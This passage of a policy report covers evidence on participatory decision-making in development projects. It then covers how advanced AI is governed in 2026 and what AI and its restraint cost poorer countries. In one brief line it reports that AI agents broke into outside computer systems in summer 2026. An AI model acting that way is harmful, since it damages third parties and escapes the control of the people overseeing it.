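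Olken looked for elite capture by asking village and hamlet heads for their preferences before the decision and comparing these with the results. He also compared the location of each project with the village head's ranking of hamlets by poverty. These comparisons can miss deals in which the losers get something later. In one village, the head had planned to use the meeting to steer the project to a hamlet whose support he needed at the next election. When he learned there would be a vote, he persuaded another hamlet to back the same project by promising to lobby for a road there.

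The clearest effect was on acceptance. In villages that voted, people were 21 percentage points more likely to say the project matched their wishes, 18 points more likely to expect to benefit, and 13 points more likely to be satisfied with the programme as a whole. They were no happier with the village head or the president, so this was not just a general improvement in mood. They were also 17 points more likely to say they would contribute labour, money or food, but Olken interviewed them before any construction began, and nobody checked whether they did contribute. Only about a quarter of the proposals later received money.

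In the Indonesian villages that voted, people became more satisfied even with general projects of the same kind that a meeting would have chosen. This can be read as good news for democracy, since people accept a decision more readily when they have had a fair chance to make it, and measures that people accept are easier to carry out. The same effect is also useful to anyone who wants consent without giving up much power. The votes determined what the village proposed, so they were not tokenism, but satisfaction surveys are not enough to distinguish a fair decision from a popular one.

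Another Indonesian experiment, summarised by Madajewicz and colleagues, also found greater acceptance without better results. When communities chose which households were poor enough to receive aid, they were somewhat worse than a central formula at identifying those below the official poverty line, but people were much more satisfied with the outcome. The communities were partly using a different idea of poverty, so their choices were not necessarily wrong.

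### Whether habits change in Sierra Leone

Supporters of participation often hope that practice will change local politics, so that women and poor people who have had a say once will continue to have one. In *Community Driven Development in Sierra Leone*, Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2016) tested this with a programme that gave villages money for local projects and required them to involve women and other marginalised groups. A lottery assigned half of the study's 236 villages to the programme. To avoid relying on what people said about themselves, the researchers also gave villages new decisions to make, such as a choice between two gifts, and observed who took part.

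Public facilities and the local economy improved in the short run. The researchers found no lasting effect on how villages made decisions or worked together, or on whether they involved marginalised people. Villagers followed the rules while the programme required it, then largely returned to their earlier practices.

In *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023) studied the programme again 11 years after it began. The large gains in public facilities and market activity had lasted, and there were now modest positive effects on institutions. The researchers had also asked experts to predict the results, and policymakers in Sierra Leone were too optimistic. People who work with participatory projects can advise on them, but their confidence is evidently not a substitute for measuring the results.

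The study cannot show that participation produced the better facilities. It compared villages that had the programme with villages that received nothing, and the money alone might have built the same schools and markets. In Bangladesh, by contrast, every village that received the offer got the same wells on the same terms, so the differences in results between the three processes can only come from how people decided.

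### Evidence from larger decisions

Researchers can assign wells at random, but no government would let them do so with a river basin or a national adaptation plan, so they have to compare decisions that were going to happen anyway. In *Does Stakeholder Participation Improve Environmental Governance?* (2023), Jens Newig and colleagues coded 305 published cases of environmental decision-making, mostly in Europe and North America, for how people took part and how well the decision protected the environment. Decisions tended to be more protective where participants had real power over them.

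This is the best large comparison of its kind, but it measures what authorities decided, and a river may stay polluted because a strict plan was never carried out. Selection also remains a problem. Authorities may share power mainly where they expect participants to agree with them, and researchers may prefer to write about interesting successes. The researchers could adjust only for differences that the case reports mentioned.

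*Adaptation Interventions and Their Effect on Vulnerability in Developing Countries* (Siri Eriksen and colleagues, 2021) reviews internationally funded adaptation projects and finds that some reinforced people's vulnerability, shifted it to others or created new kinds. One reason was that people took part unequally in designing and carrying out the projects, so those who were already better off could direct the benefits towards themselves. This resembles the unregulated process in Bangladesh, where the village had power but only a few villagers used it. The review does not show how often projects go wrong in these ways.

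Many studies of participation do not measure results for residents. *Participation and co-production in climate adaptation* (Sartorius, Geddes and colleagues, 2024) reviews 60 papers on coastal and island communities in Europe. In co-production, researchers and residents decide together what to study and what to do about it. But the projects tended to use conventional methods, in which researchers collect information from residents and take it away. The projects also often treated a community as if its members were all alike. They put the most emphasis on producing knowledge, so a project may teach people about erosion without protecting their homes from it.

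Public participation in American cities and counties has often been limited too. In *Understanding how justice is considered in climate adaptation approaches*, Brousseau, Stern and colleagues examined 101 local climate plans published between 2010 and 2021. Most plans identified especially vulnerable groups, but the cities and counties involved these groups mainly through one-off events rather than in continuing decisions. The plans also contained little about the harm their proposed measures might do.

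Demo Finland's *Democratic practices in climate change adaptation*, published in January 2026, assessed programmes in The Gambia, Kenya, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Uganda and Zambia. The assessors read programme documents, interviewed 41 people and scored each programme on 14 indicators of participation, transparency and justice. They found that communities could increasingly propose and advise on particular investments, but did not control a programme's overall direction. Funders' rules were part of the cause. For example, the Green Climate Fund often works through international organisations, which left communities less room to set strategy or manage the work.

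The scores measure how fair the process was, not what it achieved. The assessors assumed, based on earlier research, that better participation makes lasting benefits more likely and maladaptation less likely. That may well be true, but a programme's high score is not evidence for it. The interviews were also unevenly distributed, with nine each in Sierra Leone and Zambia and only one in Nigeria, by far the largest of the six countries.

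### Which features seem to matter

The case for *delegating power* is moderately strong, but only when it is combined with other rules. Newig and colleagues found it linked to better decisions across many cases, but in Bangladesh, letting villages choose without conditions achieved no more than letting the staff choose. For some tasks, outsiders do better. Madajewicz and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Olken on road building in Indonesia, in which government audits reduced corruption more than monitoring by villagers did. The villagers' monitoring reduced only the money missing from wages, not from materials, perhaps because workers notice when they have not been paid but cannot easily tell how much gravel is under a road.

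*Decision rules* have the best experimental support, although it comes mainly from one region of one country. The consensus process combined an open meeting, places for women and poor people, and unanimity, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Unanimity may do little if nobody dares to object. Wider participation does not always weaken elites. A later experiment in Afghanistan found that votes reduced elites' influence, but a historical study of Swedish local government found that elites could capture direct democracy more easily than elected councils.

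There is less evidence on *facilitation*, which means running a fair meeting and drawing out people who would otherwise stay quiet. Staff facilitated meetings in the consensus villages, but the people who spoke were still overwhelmingly high-status men. The powerful may nonetheless have behaved better because others could refuse to agree. Good facilitation need not be expensive. The consensus process cost the organisation about as much as the top-down one, and the unregulated process was at most 20% cheaper, though residents of the consensus villages had to give up somewhat more of their time.

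*Funding* is the hardest to judge. A village that contributes to a project has a reason to choose carefully and look after what it builds. But contributions also make poor people pay for services that others may get free, and in Bangladesh they effectively let rich residents buy a well. Every village there had to pay the same share, so the experiment could not test whether asking for money helped. It suggests that organisers should consider who contributes as well as how much the village raises.

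Habib and colleagues also cite a comparison of five earlier studies, which found that efforts to involve citizens in public services worked better where services were initially worse. Together with the results from Gopalganj, this suggests that organisers should concentrate on decisions that matter a great deal to participants. Consultations about trivial matters use up people's limited time and courage.

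### Decisions larger than a village

The Javanese villages that Olken studied had a median population of about 1,500 households. Residents of a village that size may know who keeps promises and who locks the gate, and they can see whether a well exists and who uses it. None of this holds for a river basin with millions of inhabitants, let alone the whole world. A consensus meeting at that scale would need representatives, and someone would have to choose them first.

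Group size has mixed effects. *Group Size and Collective Action* (Cocciolo, Habib and Tompsett, 2019) studied another Bangladeshi water programme, using random assignment and a rule that split communities above a certain size to compare otherwise similar people in larger and smaller groups. Each person made less effort in larger groups, but those groups were still somewhat more successful at installing safe wells.

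The village well model may explain why. If the powerful household faces 999 others instead of nine, the village loses nearly 10,000 instead of 85 when the well is closed, yet each household still gains only about 10 by objecting, so most will leave that to somebody else. But a larger group is more likely to include one person who will object on everyone's behalf, and one veto is enough. That person may not have a seat at a meeting of representatives, and under majority rule a single objector can only try to persuade the rest.

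The experiments also involved lower stakes than decisions about floods and emissions cuts. Villagers were deciding about benefits such as wells and roads, and the worst outcome for most of them was that someone else got the benefit. People living below an embankment could lose their homes. They have more reason to object, which according to the model should make participation more effective, but others also have more reason to overrule them. No experiment has randomly assigned methods for deciding who gets flooded, and it is hard to imagine how one could be ethical.

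Voting is the easiest method to expand, because casting a ballot takes ten minutes whatever the size of the country. The Indonesian results suggest that voting would increase acceptance, but they give much less reason to expect different decisions, particularly if people other than the voters draw up the options. In the African programmes, too, communities had more say over particular investments than over the strategy behind them. The evidence that participation reduces harm therefore comes from choices such as where to put a well. Affected people have had the least power over the decisions that distribute the largest burdens, so researchers have had the fewest chances to see what such power would change there.

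## Who decides about advanced AI today

As of the end of 2026, companies make most of the decisions about whether to train, test, release or export an advanced AI system, or restrict its use. The US and Chinese governments can overrule the companies in their own countries, and the European Union regulates what companies offer in Europe. Nearly every other government takes part only in meetings that reach non-binding conclusions.

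### Five decisions

A company in the United States can train an AI system without the federal government's permission. Its executives decide when to begin, how much computing power to use and whether to stop. OpenAI itself decided to pause training in September 2026 and will decide when to resume.

Companies also mostly decide whether to release their models. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a leading model before releasing it. Tanner and colleagues note that the arrangement is voluntary and that the order rules out any compulsory licence or approval. China requires companies to register chatbots and similar services with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, although officials designed these rules largely to control what chatbots tell people.

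The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and to demand that they restrict or withdraw a model. The EU has postponed the law's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by 16 months.

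Developers test their own systems and usually choose which outsiders may test them. CAISI, a US government centre, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But Trump's order does not mention testing, and it gives the leading role to the Treasury and two security agencies. The government may therefore see a model early without checking whether it is safe.

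Companies can withhold some of a system's capabilities from the public or choose not to offer it in certain countries. Governments have more control over exports. The United States decides which countries may buy the most powerful American chips, and in 2026 the Trump administration also placed an embargo on Anthropic's latest models. Cameron Kerry wrote in a commentary that the embargo had damaged the administration's own hopes of exporting American AI. The government also has influence as a customer. In June, Trump ordered national security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

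A government in the Global South can decide what happens on its own territory. It can ban a chatbot, refuse to buy it for schools or deny electricity to a data centre. But it cannot stop a company in California from training a dangerous system.

Two agreements in September 2026 slightly changed who takes part in these decisions. The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on talks that Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A few days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement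 on internal controls, outside auditors and a committee on each company's board. The U.S.-China talks would benefit people everywhere if they prevented a catastrophe, but the two governments could also agree on how much risk is acceptable without consulting anyone else who would bear it.

### The 118 countries outside

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body, found that seven countries took part in all seven of the international AI initiatives it examined, while 118 took part in none. The initiatives included principles adopted by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and by the G20 group of large economies. The others were a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by ministers of the G7 (seven rich democracies), the declarations of two AI summits, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention.

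At most seven countries could have belonged to everything on the list, because it includes a statement by G7 ministers that only G7 members could join. The 118 countries are therefore better evidence of exclusion than the seven, although some of them could have adopted the OECD's principles without joining the OECD.

The count is also out of date. In 2024, 75 of the UN's 193 members belonged to at least one of the seven initiatives. In February 2026, 86 countries signed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi, so at least 11 of them had belonged to none of the seven. The United Nations held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That number is too high if signing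 the New Delhi declaration counts as taking part, because only 107 UN members had not signed it, but he may have been using an older list.

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from three in 2017. Most countries now take part in at least one forum on AI, but the value of taking part depends on who else belongs, who sets the agenda and whether anyone must act on the result.

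| Forum | Who belongs | Who sets the agenda | Can it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 86 countries and 2 organisations signed in New Delhi | The host government | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Two co-chairs, after consultations | No |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | The panel, within the General Assembly's mandate | No |
| Network of AI evaluation bodies | 9 countries and the EU at its launch | Its members | No |
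| ISO/IEC committee on AI standards | National standards bodies | Those bodies | Only if a law or contract adopts its standards |
| G7 | 7 rich democracies and the EU, plus guests | The country in the chair | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries signed the founding agreement | Mainly China so far | No known power to do so |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | The United States | No |
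| Call for control of frontier AI | 32 countries and the European Commission | Finland and Norway | No |
| Paris Call | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | France | No |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and focused it on catastrophic risks. It invited a small group. The summit's declaration was signed by 28 countries and the EU, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. They set their own risk thresholds, and no government could punish them for breaking the promise.

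France gave its February 2025 AI summit in Paris a broader agenda, with more attention to investment and public benefit, and made India co-chair. About sixty countries, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi was the first in its series to be held in the Global South, and it focused on economic development and access to AI. The United States, Britain and China all signed the declaration. Reports give the number of signatories as either 86 or 88, and the larger figure appears to include two international organisations as well as 86 countries. The commitments are voluntary, which probably helps explain why so many governments that disagree about AI signed it.

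Holding the summit in the Global South did not bring many African leaders to it. India's foreign ministry announced twenty leaders beforehand, including vice-presidents and a crown prince. Only two represented African countries, the small island states of Mauritius and Seychelles. The list leaves out ministers and officials, so it understates Africa's presence.

Each host chooses the summit's subject, so the series can change direction every year. This gave India an opportunity it would not have had in a permanent body run from London or Washington, but a later host can drop the subject India chose. Switzerland will host the next summit in June 2027.

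### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue as a forum open to all its members. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives 163 country delegations, so about thirty members evidently did not attend. The participants included more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from business, civil society and research.

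The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia prepared the agenda through six months of consultations and ran the meeting together. This gave a Global South government a formal role in setting the agenda, which is unusual among these forums. Sessions covered AI's opportunities and implications, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights.

The meeting ended with a Co-Chairs' Summary, in which the chairs describe the discussion without asking governments to approve every sentence. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging: the promise of AI for development, the need to invest in countries that lack computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation. Few, if any, governments would openly oppose these. The summary leaves open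 who should pay for the investment and what a developer should do when its system fails a safety test.

People who spoke to Tanner and colleagues about the meeting disagreed about its value. More than one considered it the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance worldwide. Others found the discussion abstract. The United States sent an adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet approved any later sessions.

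Developing countries could already win any vote in the UN General Assembly, because their bloc has 134 members and even a two-thirds majority of all 193 member states takes only 129 votes. But the Assembly cannot order an American or Chinese company to do anything. The Security Council can impose obligations on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

### The scientific panel and its independence

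The Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose first report supplied much of the evidence for the dialogue in Geneva. Guterres chose 40 of more than 2,600 applicants and submitted their names to the Assembly, according to a United Nations transcript. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The vote placed no new obligations on American companies.

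Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve as individuals and do not represent governments. The United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* describes a mandate that ranges from the most advanced systems to AI's effects on societies and economies. The panel does not regulate anyone, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, decided against recommending policies because they thought that would politicise the panel's evidence.

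Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the United Nations for the 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that such a panel needs both scientific freedom and political legitimacy, because governments will not use findings that ignore political realities and nobody should trust findings that governments have influenced. He says a good balance between the two has made collective action possible on climate change and biodiversity.

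Funding is the most obvious threat to the panel's independence. The Assembly told Guterres to support the panel from existing resources, and a South African reporter asked him how the UN could do that when it was close to running out of cash. Guterres replied that he was sure funding could be found because the whole world had an interest in the work.

In July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) then alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the United Nations had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A shared donor does not prove that anyone changed a finding, and the panel had criticised developers for setting their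 own risk thresholds. But donors can influence a panel without changing its conclusions, for example by funding research on some dangers and not others. Disclosing what each donor funds would make such influence easier to detect.

The panel held its first meeting online in March and its second in Barbados in November, as WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports. Shortly before the second meeting, it published a brief on how countries can build their own AI capacity. In the summer, it had planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures. Governments had ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before Geneva, so the new brief may be a sign that governments can influence what the panel studies.

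The brief recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages. Models perform much worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. A developer that tests mainly in English may not notice these problems, so even a small country's testers can find some that the developer doesn't know about.

### Evaluators and standards committees

Technical bodies may have more influence on developers than large conferences, because they work out what a safety test should contain. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of government bodies that evaluate AI, usually called AI safety institutes. Kenya was the only African member at its launch. The other founding countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,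 Evaluation and Science.

Its members share methods and run joint tests. They have no power of their own to demand access to a model or stop its release, but their methods could become standard practice. Governments without trained evaluators would then have to rely on tests that other countries designed.

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, run a joint committee that writes technical standards for AI. Each participating country's standards body has one vote, so Rwanda's vote would count as much as Germany's. A draft standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. But experts settle most of the wording over years of meetings before the vote, and large companies can afford to send staff to all of them.

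AI standards are voluntary until a government or a buyer requires them. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows standards recognised by the EU is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. European standards bodies write these standards, but companies elsewhere will also read them if they want to sell in Europe. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is also working on ways to compare AI models. At its July 2026 summit, a Chinese state research institute invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and resources.

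### Clubs around Washington and Beijing

Some forums attract poorer countries by offering access to technology. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier and wants to base in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a place to cooperate more closely on innovation. Members may gain training or cheaper computing power, but there is no sign so far that they will have a say over what Chinese companies build.

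The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The State Department plans grants of $1 million to $50 million, starting with a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. Panama can bargain because it controls an important trade route, and countries with rare minerals may be able to do the same.

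The G7 does not claim to be global, but AI companies pay attention to it. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others to lunch with the leaders at the June summit in Évian. India, Brazil, Kenya, Egypt and South Korea took part in the discussions as guests, so they could argue for changes but could not stop the members from adopting a text.

A third kind of club includes both companies and poorer countries. Tanner and colleagues describe the AI for Good Global Commission, which Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch in July. Its roughly 44 members include leaders of Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, as well as the heads of Nvidia and Amazon. The commission's priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which is important but has little to do with whether a company should train a more dangerous model.

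### Three calls in the autumn of 2026

Safety returned to the agenda after AI agents broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026. On 21 September, Finland and Norway published a call for control of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and to give countries in every region access to expertise. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when an AI system reaches a certain level of capability.

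The call to keep AI under human control launched with 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that 22 countries signed. Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries to sign at the launch. By November, the total was 32 countries and the Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

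Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the call creates no agency and leaves the capability thresholds undefined. The United States and China did not sign at the launch. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who wrote the call, prefer different forums. Stubb would like an institution similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency within the United Nations, while Støre hopes that the G7 and G20 will take up the issue because they are more focused than the United Nations. The choice of forum matters a great deal to Togo, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the G20.

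French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty people in Paris on 9 November, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary. Sierra Leone was the only African country on the French presidency's list of participating leaders, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Companies that signed the resulting Paris Call promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm in other countries. This could help people in the Global South, who today would probably have to sue a developer in a distant court.

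The third call came from Barbados, which hosted a special summit on AI safety with the United Nations in Bridgetown on 23 November. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, explained the choice of host in an interview with Goldberg for *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. He said countries most exposed to global problems should help shape decisions about them, not merely adapt to decisions made elsewhere.

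Guterres asked member states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants proposed regional pools of specialised chips that several countries could share. Gill wants countries to use the framework to agree on common terms, comparable tests and ways of reporting incidents, and then write their own laws. He does not want it to become a treaty or a single set of rules for the world.

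Guterres also wants a fund to build AI capacity, starting with about three billion dollars, which is less than half of what the hardware for xAI's largest supercomputer cost in 2025. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that the final appeal names no donors and that there is no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

### Access without influence

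Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained at the summit that small states often get no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them. She agreed that a developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacks a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. She wants this cutoff power to be a condition of sale.

A buyer can reasonably ask for this, but a market as small as Barbados has little bargaining power on its own, and the company could decline to sell there. Such a switch would also be useless against an agent that attacks the bank from abroad, because the attacker would not be using a system the government had bought.

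Mottley is complaining about a lack of influence over AI, while companies and rich governments mostly offer access to it. At the same summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that AI should spread faster in the Global South. Faster spread may well help the people who use AI, and it would also bring Microsoft customers. The UN panel attributes the gap between countries to both unequal access and unequal capacity to influence how AI develops. The Co-Chairs' Summary from Geneva makes a similar point, so governments that want more influence can at least cite a UN document.

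Some critics think that new international forums are a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, says politicians have lost control of the companies, not the technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could hold developers liable under existing laws. That would probably be faster, but it would leave the decision with EU and US officials, and Malawians, for example, would have to hope that those officials care about harm in Malawi.

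Defenders of universal forums reply that countries need knowledge before they can use formal power. According to figures Gill cited, low-income countries have six teams that respond to computer security incidents, while high-income countries have 500. A government without such a team might not notice that an AI agent had entered its systems, let alone prove which company was responsible. Training and shared tests would therefore be useful even if no treaty follows.

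The argument about norms is weaker but has some merit. A voluntary principle can become binding when someone with power adopts it. In his message to Bridgetown, Macron proposed that companies be required to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain market access. Developers would take notice if the EU or India did this, but they might not if only Barbados did. Norms from universal forums may therefore reach companies mainly through governments that already have large markets.

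### India is not Togo

Governments in the Global South have very different chances of having influence. India has well over a billion people, many of the world's software engineers and a market that AI companies badly want. It co-chaired the Paris summit, then hosted the next one and joined Pax Silica during it. It also belongs to the G20 and took part as a guest in Évian. An Indian minister with a complaint about an American company can raise it in several forums and threaten to regulate the company at home.

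The United Arab Emirates has a small population but plenty of capital and energy. It develops its own AI models, called Falcon, including one for the Emirati dialect, and it signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. It can invest in advanced AI, so it has less need to ask for a role in decisions about it.

Kenya has much less money, but it has been unusually successful at getting into small groups. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, helped found the network of AI evaluators, attended the G7 as a guest and joined the Finnish-Norwegian call. This gives Kenyan officials experience and contacts that their neighbours lack, and perhaps early warning of richer countries' plans, but it doesn't give Kenya a vote over what OpenAI trains.

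Togo has a vote in the General Assembly and a seat on the AI for Good Commission. Its leaders can speak to the head of Nvidia at the commission, but they could buy Nvidia's most powerful chips only if the US government allowed it. Togo has no large market to close and no leading AI company to regulate. India has managed to get a hearing, but this does not help Togo much, because India negotiates for itself and may compete with Togo for chips and investment.

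Togo would benefit most from rules that give every country the same rights, as the Montreal Protocol did when it extended the terms won by India and China to small states. India has some bargaining power over AI today, but no comparable treaty yet exists to extend what India wins to Togo.

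## What AI and its restraint cost poorer countries

Togo has almost no say over advanced AI, but people there will be harmed in some way whatever other countries decide. If companies keep developing it, people in Togo may suffer *harm from AI itself*, such as fraud, cyberattacks, lost work or a catastrophe. *Producing AI* takes poorly paid data work, water and electricity. *Restraining AI* could delay its benefits, cut people off from the best systems or keep today's leaders ahead permanently.

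AI imposes three kinds of burden, which come from the harm it does, the measures taken to restrain it, and the work of producing it. Floods impose the first two kinds, through damage and the measures against it, but not the third, because nobody has to produce a flood. One person can bear all three of AI's burdens. A Kenyan data worker may do unpleasant work for little pay, then lose that work because a new model can label its own images or because a pause in development leaves less to label.

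### Harm from AI itself

Lost work is the easiest of these harms to estimate, though not very accurately. In *Unlocking the Potential*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026) compared what current AI can do with the abilities each occupation requires, then considered which jobs would still need a person for social, ethical or physical reasons. They estimate that AI could replace about 13% of jobs in Sub-Saharan Africa and would probably help with another 10%. The remaining jobs, many of them on farms, involve little that current AI can do. In Europe and the Americas, about 30% of jobs are at risk of replacement.

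The method assumes that an accountant in Lusaka does much the same tasks as one in London. It is also based on current AI, and the researchers expect the list of affected jobs to change quickly. A smaller share of lost jobs doesn't mean less hardship for each person who loses one, since many African workers have no unemployment insurance.

A country's exposure to fraud and cyberattacks depends more on how well it can defend itself than on whether it uses AI. Mobile money accounts have spread quickly in Africa, so criminals can reach many people who have never used a chatbot. Low-income countries also have very few teams that respond to cyberattacks. An AI catastrophe would harm these countries too, although they would have benefited least from AI beforehand.

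### Power for data centres

Data centres need power around the clock, but about half of Sub-Saharan Africa's people have no reliable electricity, and 78% of firms report routine power cuts. The region's data centres have a capacity of about 0.4 gigawatts, less than 1% of the world's total. However, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have announced a billion-dollar data centre campus in Kenya that would run on geothermal energy.

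Schindler and colleagues calculate that if the region had only 0.5% of the world's AI data centre capacity by 2035, it would need about 14 gigawatts to power it, a tenth of the region's generating capacity in 2023. This implies about 2,800 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide, twenty times the region's 2023 generating capacity, so the estimate depends on growth continuing at a pace that may prove impossible.

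A data centre can also help its neighbours. Investors may build a power station to supply a large, steady customer when they would not build one for villages. The contracts determine whether the villages get any of the electricity. If the data centre takes power from the existing grid instead, other users may have more power cuts.

### Google's data centre in Cerrillos

In early 2020, Google received environmental approval for a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. The country had been in drought for about a decade, and residents and local officials feared for the aquifer under the city. After an early court fight, Google disclosed that the centre would use 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, according to Semafor's *Chile Google data center gets permit partially revoked*. That is enough for about 50,000 people using 150 litres each. Google later said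 it would cool the servers with air instead.

The opponents took their case to Chile's Second Environmental Tribunal (Montes Cáceres, 2024, *Gobernanza y paradigma de los data centers*), which partially reversed Google's data center permit in February 2024. The court told Google to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer, taking into account a possible change of cooling system, according to the ruling quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Chile partially reverses Google data center permit over water use concerns*. Accounts differ on how much of the original assessment the court rejected.

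In September 2024, Google gave up the 2020 application. It promised to start again with an air-cooled centre at the same location, AméricaEconomía reported. Chile's economy minister, Nicolás Grau, welcomed this because the country would keep the investment, according to bne IntelliNews' *Google scraps $200mn Chile data centre plan over environmental concerns*.

The residents' participation was more than token because their objections could change the result, and anyone can trace how they did, from the disclosure of the water use to the ruling and the new design. CBS News also credits the community's complaints with bringing closer official scrutiny of the project. The residents had no veto, but they could go to a court that could withdraw a permit before anyone had pumped the water.

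Their success was limited to local effects. Air cooling usually needs more electricity, so the new design may move part of the burden from the aquifer to the power grid. Google planned the centre before the current AI boom, and the case did not address which systems would run there or whether they were safe. Chile is also richer than most countries in the Global South and has specialised courts. A company that meets resistance in Santiago might build somewhere without such courts.

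### When Washington cut off access

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding weaknesses in their own software. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that this included its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

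Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other American and foreign partners.

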